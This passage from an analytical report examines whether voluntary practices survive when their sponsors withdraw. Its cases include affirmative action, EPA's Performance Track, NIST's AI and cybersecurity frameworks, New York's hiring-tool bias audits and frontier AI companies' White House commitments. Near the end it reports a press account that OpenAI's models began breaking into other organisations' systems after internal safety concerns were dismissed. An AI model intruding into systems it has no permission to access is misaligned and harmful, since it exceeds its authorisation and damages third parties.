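Some of the evidence does not match Miller's findings. Miller describes an earlier study by Fidan Kurtulus, which used much the same records and found an increase of less than 0.1 points that vanished within four years. Miller attributes the difference to method. A later Census Bureau working paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, applied an approach based on Miller's to companies that won contracts between 2000 and 2014 and found no effect on the employment or hiring of any minority group. The order was still in force, so a programme can apparently lose its effect without being withdrawn or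 rewritten.

That result may have another explanation. Dobbin reports that contractors and other companies mostly ended up with the same personnel practices. If so, a company that won its first contract in 2005 was already doing much of what the order required, and a comparison would find no difference however useful the practices were. Research on the AI RMF could have the same problem. If every large bank tests its models for bias, the framework will seem to make no difference when researchers compare banks that cite NIST with banks that don't, even if the practice began with NIST.

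### Which practices were worth keeping

It matters which practices survived. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined seven of them at 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, comparing each workplace before and after it adopted a practice. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

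| Practice | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The changes are modest in absolute terms. A committee, for example, raised the share of Black women among managers from about 1.4% to 1.8%. The three practices in the top rows, which all make somebody responsible for progress, had the broadest effects. Training, which is meant to change how managers think, had no measurable benefit on average. Kalev and colleagues also found that training and the other programmes tended to work better where somebody was responsible for results.

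The method has a weakness. A new chief executive might set up a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the promotions would be wrongly attributed to the committee. The result still helps to interpret what happened after 1981, because the diversity programmes that continued under the new name included some that worked and some that did not. A company that kept its training course but dissolved its committee would have appeared to keep its programme while losing the effective part.

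The lender's equivalent of the committee is the executive who must respond when the approval gap is too wide. If NIST's edit leads the lender to remove that executive's name from the procedure, the quarterly report may continue for years without anyone having to act on it.

### The retreat from diversity programmes in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025, more than 59 years after Johnson signed it. The replacement, Executive Order 14173, required contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, and a false certificate could expose them to claims for fraud against the government. This gave companies a reason to worry about running diversity programmes, whereas Reagan's officials had stopped asking whether they ran them.

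This difference affects what we can learn from companies' reactions. A company that drops a practice because its sponsor has lost interest had little commitment to it, but one that drops a practice because it has become legally risky may have valued it quite highly. The order to NIST is closer to the first situation, at least on paper, since it attaches no penalty to testing a model for bias. A cautious company may still see a legal risk, having watched what happened to diversity programmes six months earlier.

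Public documents make it possible to distinguish, roughly, between changes in wording and changes in programmes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped from its 2024 annual report a sentence used in earlier reports that committed it to diversity, equity and inclusion. That edit changed only the wording, but Google also told its staff in February 2025 that it would no longer set hiring targets for under-represented groups, which changed recruiters' goals. Meta went further in January 2025. It disbanded its diversity team, ended its rule that managers consider a diverse range of candidates for each opening, and closed a programme for buying from diverse suppliers. It also promised new programmes on fair and consistent treatment for everyone, which might replace the old ones or might only soften the announcement that they were ending.

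Not every company changed its diversity policy. Costco's board defended its policy, and in January 2025 about 98% of shareholder votes went against a proposal to examine the policy's risks.

The timing makes it hard to say how much of this the president's order caused. Meta announced its changes eleven days before Trump signed it. Several companies, including Ford and Walmart, had already cut back in 2024 under pressure from conservative activists. After the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, companies' lawyers began asking whether corporate programmes were legally safe. Some firms were probably responding to all of these pressures, and others may have welcomed a reason to drop programmes they had never much believed in.

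Useful evidence of whether companies have kept their diversity practices includes whether someone still reviews promotion figures and whether recruiters still have to advertise each post. Counting how often company filings use the word "diversity" is not enough. In the 1980s, a fall in the use of "affirmative action" would have looked like abandonment, even though many companies were continuing the practices under a new label. Showing whether hiring changed will also take several years of staffing records, as it did in the studies of the 1980s.

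### The closure of Performance Track

Performance Track, a voluntary programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), comes closer to the AI RMF in legal status. The EPA started it in 2000, under President Clinton, and called it its flagship. Member factories and other sites had to stay in substantial compliance with the law and make progress toward environmental goals they set themselves, which went beyond legal requirements. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, gave them low priority for routine inspections, and relaxed some of their paperwork. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that 783 sites took part over the life of the programme. Of the 547 members at the end, 142 belonged to five organisations, including 3M, Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service.

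In March 2009 Lisa Jackson, President Obama's new head of the EPA, ended the programme with a memorandum. *No More Freebies at EPA* (Common Dreams, 2009), a column that welcomed the decision, presented it as the end of an era of leniency toward polluters. The programme had lasted through eight years of a Republican administration, but supporters of the new Democratic one thought it too soft. A sponsor may withdraw a voluntary framework because it requires either too little or too much of companies.

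Coglianese and Nash's research concentrates on who joined, why they joined and what they achieved as members. Finding out whether members kept pursuing their goals afterward would have required collecting the same figures from the same sites after the EPA stopped asking for them, and from similar sites that had never joined.

Even good figures would have been hard to interpret. On the day the programme closed, members lost their public recognition, which may have weakened their reasons to do more than the law required. They also lost their low priority for inspections, which may have strengthened their reasons to obey it. If a factory's emissions had stayed level in 2010, that could have meant either that these two effects cancelled out or that the programme had never affected its emissions.

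Research by Coglianese and Nash makes the second possibility a serious one. They spent several years comparing members with similar sites outside the programme, using case studies and a survey, and found no evidence for the EPA's claim that members were among the best environmental performers in the country. Members differed mainly in being keener to deal with government and community groups. *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, a shorter article on the same research in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success".

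If members were mostly distinguished by their outreach rather than their environmental performance, closing Performance Track took away an audience for them and perhaps not much else. That would be consistent with ceremonial adoption, though some sites may have done serious work. The EPA was unlikely to notice the effects of the closure, because it lacked even a consistent count of its voluntary programmes. Its inspector general reported in 2007 that the total ranged from 54 to 133, depending on the source.

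NIST may be creating a similar gap, since it keeps no list of the companies that use the AI RMF. There will be no official record of what those companies did before the revision, so researchers who want to measure its effect would have to start collecting information while version 1.0 is still current.

### Why the Cybersecurity Framework lasted

NIST has written another voluntary framework, for cybersecurity, which has remained in use under presidents of both parties. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, after Congress had failed to pass a law on protecting power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure from hackers. NIST published version 1.0 a year later. It sorted a company's security work into five functions, called identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In May 2017 President Trump, who was reversing many of Obama's policies, ordered every federal agency to use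 the framework to manage its own risks. NIST updated it in 2018, and again in February 2024 under President Biden, when version 2.0 added a sixth function, govern, and addressed organisations of every kind.

Several factors may explain why the NIST Cybersecurity Framework has lasted. Congress gave NIST a standing role in developing voluntary cybersecurity standards in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014. The government has also used the framework itself since 2017, so an abrupt rewrite would disrupt its own agencies. Companies have built the framework into supplier contracts and security products. They also suffer much of the damage when they are hacked, so they have a reason to work on security whoever is president.

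Comparing the Cybersecurity Framework with the AI RMF helps to narrow these down, because both are voluntary, come from the same agency and rest on acts of Congress. The AI RMF's statute did not stop the White House from ordering deletions, so a statute is evidently not enough. The most obvious remaining difference is the subject, since both parties oppose ransomware but disagree sharply about diversity and misinformation. The AI RMF also had less time to become established before the presidency changed parties, but the difference was small, at two years against three.

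This suggests that the politically neutral parts of the AI RMF are reasonably safe. A future president of either party would have little reason to delete the subcategories on security or AI system inventories. The fairness material is more exposed. Even if a later president restored it, the next one could remove it again. A lender might reasonably decide not to base a permanent procedure on text that changes with each election.

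The Cybersecurity Framework's survival is weak evidence of how well companies follow it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no method to determine how far companies in their sectors had adopted it. Companies also had no obligation to move from one version to the next. A firm that had organised its work around the original five functions could ignore the sixth without many of its customers knowing.

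### New editions of ISO standards

Companies certified to an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard cannot keep their certification under an old edition indefinitely. ISO published new editions of its quality standard, ISO 9001, and its environmental standard, ISO 14001, in September 2015. Certificates to the earlier editions were no longer valid after September 2018, so suppliers whose customers required certification had to pass an audit against the new text. ISO scheduled the next editions of both standards for 2026.

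A sponsor can also add requirements to an audited standard quickly. In February 2024 ISO added a short passage to ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and many of its other management standards, requiring companies to determine whether climate change was a relevant issue for them. Companies had no three-year transition period, and auditors could raise the matter at their next visit. The US government later ordered the removal of climate change from the AI RMF, so a multinational company may soon follow one standard that covers the subject and another that omits it.

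The passage required very little, however. A company that considered the question and decided that climate change was irrelevant to, say, the quality of its accounting software could still pass. An edit that reaches every certified company may mainly add a line to the minutes of a management meeting. Boiral's case studies of Canadian firms found that much of the work on ISO 14001 was done for the auditors' benefit, which suggests that this response would be common.

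The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 dropped an earlier requirement that companies keep a quality manual. Auditors stopped asking for one, but a company that found its manual useful could keep it and still be certified. The threat of losing a certificate can force a company to adopt a new practice, but it can force the company to abandon an old one only if the new text forbids it.

If ISO ever removed a passage on fairness from ISO/IEC 42001, a certified lender would probably notice within a few years, because it would have to reread the whole standard before its next audit. Someone might then ask why the lender was still paying for a bias test that the auditor no longer asked to see. The revision would give managers an occasion to drop the test, but would not require them to.

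The AI RMF has no certificate to expire, so nothing forces a company to have that meeting. If NIST deletes text, established users will probably adopt the change slowly and unevenly, for instance when a bank hires a new head of risk or buys compliance software built on the revised version. But companies that first adopt the framework after the revision will start from a document that may not include the bias test.

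## Surveys, interviews and compliance checks at companies that use AI

Researchers would need to know what deployers do now before they could tell whether deployers change their practice when NIST revises the AI RMF. Most of the evidence comes from companies' answers about themselves, which are easy to embellish. Interviews are somewhat more reliable, since an employee has less reason than the company to flatter it. Published audits are more reliable still, at least where a law requires an outside auditor, and an official's recheck of those audits is the most reliable. The more reliable kinds of evidence are much scarcer, and the best of it concerns hiring in a single city.

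### Survey answers about the AI RMF

The most recent figures come from a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran with the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of statistics on AI. About 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents worked on AI governance, risk management or investment, in several regions but not in China. Thirty-three percent of the organisations said the AI RMF influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 36% said ISO/IEC 42001 did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). McKinsey had not offered either answer the year before, so the survey cannot measure any change since the White House ordered the deletions in July 2025.

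A framework that a company names as an influence may have had very little effect on it. Suppose four lenders all name the AI RMF as an influence in a survey. At the first, a lawyer read it once while drafting a policy. The second paid a consultant to match its existing procedures to NIST's subcategories and changed none of them. The third started a quarterly bias test because of Measure 2.11. The fourth did the same and then held back a model because of the result. All four gave the same answer, but only the last two would have a practice to drop if NIST deleted Measure 2.11.

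IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), an older survey from the main association of privacy professionals, found that 42% "utilize" the AI RMF to manage AI risk. Fewer companies should use a framework than are influenced by it, so the difference between this figure and the 33% who reported influence probably has more to do with who answered than with any decline in use.

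Some people also claim that 40 to 60% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, have adopted the AI RMF. No known survey of those companies supports this claim, so it deserves no weight. IAPP's 42% falls within the range, and someone may have misapplied it to the Fortune 500, but no evidence connects the two figures.

Missing response rates are a more general problem. McKinsey's article omits both the response rate and the survey questions. Suppose a surveyor writes to 1,000 companies, of which 200 use the AI RMF. If 30% of the users reply and only 10% of the others do, the surveyor hears from 60 users and 80 non-users and reports that 43% use the framework, when the true share is 20%. People who have built an AI governance programme are probably keener to answer questions about it, so surveys are likely to overstate use.

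More specific questions also tend to produce lower numbers. IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey answered by more than 670 people in 45 countries. Schellman, an audit firm, surveyed 525 American professionals for *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026). Credo AI sells AI governance software and Schellman certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. Schellman in particular gains if companies believe they are less ready for an audit than they thought.

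| Survey | Broad answer | More specific measure |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP and Credo AI | 77% are working on AI governance | 39% have a committee that deals with AI |
| Schellman | 74% consider themselves ready for an audit | 27% are ready, in Schellman's assessment |
| McKinsey | 30% consider equity and fairness a relevant risk | 22% actively reduce that risk |

Even the specific measures are loose. IAPP and Credo AI counted any committee "where AI is discussed among other topics", so an existing privacy committee would qualify if it added AI to its agenda. About half of the respondents working on AI governance had no such committee. About 30% of organisations that did not yet use AI also reported working on AI governance. They may have been planning ahead, or they may have counted very little activity as governance work.

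Case studies in the same report give a better idea of what a serious programme might look like. At Mastercard, staff screen AI projects for risk and send those that may be high-risk to a council of senior leaders, who advise on how to reduce the risk. This is Mastercard's own account, and it mentions no project that the council stopped. Mastercard also traces the programme to its preparations for European privacy law and to a merger of two teams in 2022, both before NIST published the AI RMF. If Mastercard said in a survey that it follows the NIST framework, much of the practice it was reporting would be older than the framework.

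### Less work on fairness after 2025

One result in McKinsey's survey is more directly relevant to the edits. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations actively reducing risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22% in a year. That was the largest fall among the thirteen risks covered in both rounds of the survey. Over the same period, the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The share working on environmental impact, another subject close to those on the White House's list, rose from 4% to 6%.

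If McKinsey had sampled about 500 organisations at random in both years, chance alone would rarely move the fairness figure by more than about five points. The seven-point fall is therefore probably real, though singling out the largest of thirteen changes weakens the evidence. Its cause is less clear. The figure combines American companies with others that have little reason to care about the White House's view of diversity programmes. Companies were also adopting AI agents, which can act without a person approving each step, and may have moved staff from fairness work to security.

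Some companies may have kept their bias tests but renamed them accuracy checks, which would make McKinsey's survey show less work on fairness and more on inaccuracy. The two figures did move that way, but they would also have done so if companies had become more worried about chatbots inventing facts. To tell these explanations apart, McKinsey would need to ask companies which tests they run.

In the same survey, the share of organisations that named a US presidential executive order on AI as an influence rose from 19% to 21%, although Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some respondents may have kept practices they had built for Biden's order. Others may have been thinking of Trump's own orders, which call for quite different things. The answer category covers both, so the rise may not mean that Biden's order still had influence.

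### What responsible-AI staff report

Interviewers can ask what happened when a test went badly, which a survey with fixed answers cannot capture. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers described gaps between their companies' policies, practices and outcomes. They struggled to get attention when product teams were rushing to launch. Ethical problems are hard to quantify, and their companies rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on to learn about a product and influence it. Raising a problem could therefore be personally risky, especially for staff from marginalised groups.

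This qualifies the theory that in-house specialists sustain a practice after its sponsor loses interest. The personnel managers Dobbin studied ran departments that every large employer needed. Ali's interviewees often had to persuade product teams that had no obligation to cooperate, so a line in a federal framework might have been one of their few sources of authority. Deleting that line could weaken their position more than a similar deletion would have weakened a personnel manager's in 1983. Ali's interviewees worked at technology companies, though, and a bank's model-risk team is usually more secure because bank supervisors expect banks to have such a team.

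No comparable interview study seems to have followed such teams through 2025 and 2026. Job cuts alone would be poor evidence of the edits' effect, because companies were already reorganising these teams under a president who supported the AI RMF. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate office for responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year.

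McKinsey's figures suggest that companies were not abandoning AI governance overall. The share that gave main responsibility for it to specialised AI governance staff rose from 14% to 17%, and the share with nobody in charge fell from 9% to 5%. (Stanford HAI's summary describes the first change as 17% growth in such roles, but its chart shows a rise of three percentage points in the share of organisations.) The figures don't show whether these staff include the people who used to test for bias. A company could dismiss its fairness researchers, hire a specialist in the security of AI agents, and still appear in the survey to have strengthened its governance.

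Companies with a clear owner for responsible AI also scored higher on McKinsey's four-point maturity scale, averaging up to 2.6 against 1.8 for those without one. Kalev and colleagues similarly found that diversity programmes worked better where somebody was responsible for results, but they measured who became a manager, while McKinsey's respondents described their own programmes. McKinsey's scale also measures governance, so having an owner may raise the score without changing anything else.

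### The search for New York's bias audits

In New York City, researchers can check published documents instead of relying on survey answers, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Since July 2023 the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The lender's model, which approved 76% of one group and 62% of the other, would score 0.82 and just pass if it were a hiring tool. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

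Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' posted audits and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and the researchers then checked their findings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had posted both. The rate of audits was little higher among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, where the students found 14. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

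The missing audits do not prove that 95% of these employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others could have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers with the same software could therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

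One employer replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York because of the law. It therefore had no audit to post. Counting documents can miss this kind of change, and it can also exaggerate a law's effect.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors had told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken its audit down before the students began, and a copy that others had saved showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

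A lawyer could reasonably have advised an employer to keep quiet. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 might help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The incentive is similar under the AI RMF, which imposes no fines. A lender that follows Measure 2.11 documents its own gaps in approval rates, and publishing them may give evidence to a future plaintiff. If a lender's website shows no bias test after NIST's revision, outsiders will not know whether the lender stopped testing, never tested, or tests every quarter without disclosing it.

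### What the audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of a larger collection of audits. They gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. Such software often ranks or filters candidates automatically, though not always in a way the law covers.

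Many of the audits could not have shown applicants whether a tool disadvantaged people of their sex or race. Some relied on test data, some combined results in ways that the reports did not explain, and many lacked the sex or race of a large number of applicants. Missing data can change the result considerably. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women who did not advance, the ratio would be 0.70. That is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. This is a case of means–ends decoupling, because an employer can hire the auditor, pay for the work and post the result, and still may not know whether its tool disadvantages women.

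Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier result. The city kept no public archive. Anyone who compares companies before and after a change to the AI RMF could face the same problem.

The best check on New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law came from the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state. The Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a report published in December 2025, called it ineffective. City officials had examined 32 posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review. The staff also placed test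 calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The city relied on complaints to find violations, so this made inspectors even less likely to contact an employer.

The 17 are potential problems, and several may concern the same employer. But these employers had at least posted something, so they were presumably more careful than average. As in Gujarat, a second check found much worse compliance than the first. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so posted audits may become more common and more accurate. Any such improvement would come from better enforcement, since the duty itself has been in force all along.

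Outsiders could therefore learn little about New York's employers, even though the law requires some of them to publish audits. Few did, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest were required to. High estimates of the AI RMF's use are even harder to check, because the framework does not require companies to publish anything. Deployers may still follow the framework without leaving public evidence. Bank examiners can read files that outside researchers cannot, and a company may do more to follow a framework that lets it keep the results private than to follow a law that makes it publish them.

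### A simulated company applies the AI RMF

None of this evidence shows where inside a company efforts to follow the framework fail. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) used a simulation set at a lender to study that question in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*. They gave the AI RMF to a language model, GPT-5.5, and asked it to respond as one of four people: a top executive, a business line executive, a middle manager, or the person who runs the system day to day.

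The simulated lender had two AI systems. One was a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan. The other was an assistant built on a language model, which helps loan officers assess applications. For each system the simulated employee faced one of three hard cases:

- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, with no clear cause and nobody clearly accountable
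- a gradual change in how staff used the system, with too much reliance on its output

Simons and Broniatowski combined four roles, two systems and three cases, and ran each of the 24 combinations five times, which gave 120 answers. A language model scored every answer on four fixed criteria: whether the employee had turned the framework into tasks suited to the role, worked out who was responsible for what, produced something useful to people at other levels of the company, and reached somebody with the authority to act. The lowest of the four scores counted, so an excellent testing plan that led to no decision still scored badly.

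All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, deriving suitable tasks and assigning responsibility. Far fewer had what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning that the work would improve the company's ability to notice a problem, decide about it or correct it. All 30 answers for the top executive role had it, compared with 18 of 30 for the business-line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the system's operator. Only 22 of the 120 answers showed plausible risk reduction, which also required explaining how an action would make harm less likely or less severe.

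| Hard case | Scoring model: governance value | Scoring model: risk reduction | Assistant: governance value | Assistant: risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly justified refusal | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Apparent disparity | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Drift and over-reliance | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A manager can change a scoring model's thresholds, and a tester can monitor its error rates. With the assistant, much of the risk lies in how a loan officer reads its summary, and retraining the model may not help if the officer has stopped reading the application. The AI RMF helped the simulated staff see this problem more often than it helped them fix it.

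The disparity case, which is closest to Measure 2.11, produced the most governance value with both systems. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that signs of unequal treatment trigger familiar routines at a lender because everyone from the operator to the board recognises the legal danger. If real lenders work the same way, fair-lending law is much of the reason a bias test leads to a decision, and deleting one line from the AI RMF would matter less than weakening that law.

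Both the actors and the scorer were language models, so the simulation tests what a reader can do with NIST's text and cannot show what companies do. The simulated staff had no deadlines, budgets or careers to protect. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that they also knew unusually well who could make which decisions, so real employees might do worse. No human rater checked the scores.

Some of the results also follow from the design. The prompt made one employee a top executive, and the scorer rewarded answers that reached someone with authority, so the executive's doing best is hardly surprising. Risk reduction could count only where there was already governance value, so we learn little from the fact that it never occurred without governance value. It is more informative that 35 of the 57 answers with governance value described no convincing way to reduce the risk.

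There was also no comparison group. Every simulated employee had the AI RMF, so the results don't show how many of the 120 answers would have been as good without it. GPT-5.5's training presumably covered a good deal of lending law and model testing. Researchers could run the same cases with no framework, with version 1.0, and with a copy of version 1.0 that omits Measure 2.11. If the answers to the disparity case hardly changed, that measure would seem to add little for a well-informed reader. The model might fill in the missing measure if version 1.0 was in its training data, but an experienced risk manager might also do that from memory.

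## Scored reviews of what frontier AI developers do with their promises

Frontier developers publish much more about their safety work than lenders or employers do, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they report. Reviewers usually split each promise into yes-or-no questions, look for public evidence on each one, and add up the points. The commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 are useful to review because Biden left office in January 2025 and the next administration had other priorities.

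### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to prioritize research on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To earn the first point, a company had to identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had enough resources or authority. The promise also named bias and discrimination, but none of the four indicators measures them directly.

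Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 scores (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on roughly 240, so the scores are far better than guesswork but still depend a good deal on judgement.

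The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine companies scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-made audio and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

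The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five earned more than two of the three points, so the average could not have been above 21%. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits these scores. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, averaging 34%. That low score is surprising, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

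Scores on individual indicators varied even more. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk listed in the commitments, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

It is hard to tell how much of this the commitments caused. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think the gap more likely arose because that group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, which nobody can measure without scores from before July 2023.

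### Hidden work and hidden neglect

A zero means the reviewers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights.

An example with invented figures shows why this matters when a sponsor leaves. Suppose 60% of companies carry out a promised practice, and half of those publish evidence of it. Of the companies that don't carry it out, 10% publish something convincing enough to earn the point. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. If the sponsor loses interest and only 30% of the companies carrying out the practice still publish evidence, the score falls to 22%, although no company has stopped the practice. If some companies stop the practice but leave their evidence online, the score stays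 the same.

A high total score can hide neglect in one area, as recent events at OpenAI illustrate. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company, and that some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had the highest total in Wang and colleagues' review, which used evidence from 2024. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, the indicator closest to the reported problem.

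The scoring method makes this worse. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and three cover the security of model weights, so a company can make up for weak security with thorough documents. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

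Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government has no plans to publish the White House's framework for vetting frontier models before release. No public scorecard can therefore show whether companies follow it.

### Anthropic removes the 2023 commitments from its website

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments, which were the companies' own promises. About six weeks later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of them from its website. They included pledges to share information on managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic left up its Biden-era pledges on AI-generated sexual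 images.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). If so, the company kept the promise but stopped displaying it, which makes it harder for employees, customers and journalists to cite.

The later version of the same web page partly supports Clark's reply. As of July 2026, Anthropic still described outside testing, published model reports and research on discriminatory model outputs. Beside these practices it listed related pledges, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but not the 2023 White House commitments. The company seems to have kept its description of the work and linked it to different sponsors, much as personnel managers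 in the 1980s kept equal opportunity programmes under another name. However, the page is Anthropic's own account and gives no figures to show whether the company does as much research on bias as it did in 2024.

### Outside testing, model reports and content marking since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' review with later evidence. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. Together with reports by outside testers, it allows a rough comparison for the seven companies that signed in July 2023.

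Government testing of AI models continued and spread to more companies after the US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned Wang and colleagues' point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that let the institute test their models. In May 2026, the renamed institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

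Private testing also continued. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A year later, METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

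Company practice on public reporting is more mixed. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the documents it releases with each model. The Index gives Meta a D+ for information sharing, though it credits the company with a more detailed safety framework than before.

The evidence on content marking is thinnest. The Future of Life Institute praises Google DeepMind's watermarks. Anthropic's page mentions that Claude can produce speech but does not describe a mark on it. The page also mentions that the company is following developments in watermarking and preparing to comply with the law.

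| July 2023 signatory | Score for 2024 | Outside testing, 2025–26 | Public reports, 2025–26 | Content marking, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Continued | B- for information sharing | No separate score |
| Anthropic | 80% | Grew | Grew; B+ for information sharing | Preparing for legal duties |
| Google | 77% | Grew | B- for information sharing | Strong watermarks |
| Microsoft | 73% | Grew | No later score | No later score |
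| Amazon | 67% | No dated evidence | No later score | No later score |
| Meta | 67% | Took part in the 2026 pilot | D+ for information sharing | No separate score |
| Inflection | 37% | No later evidence | No later score | No later score |

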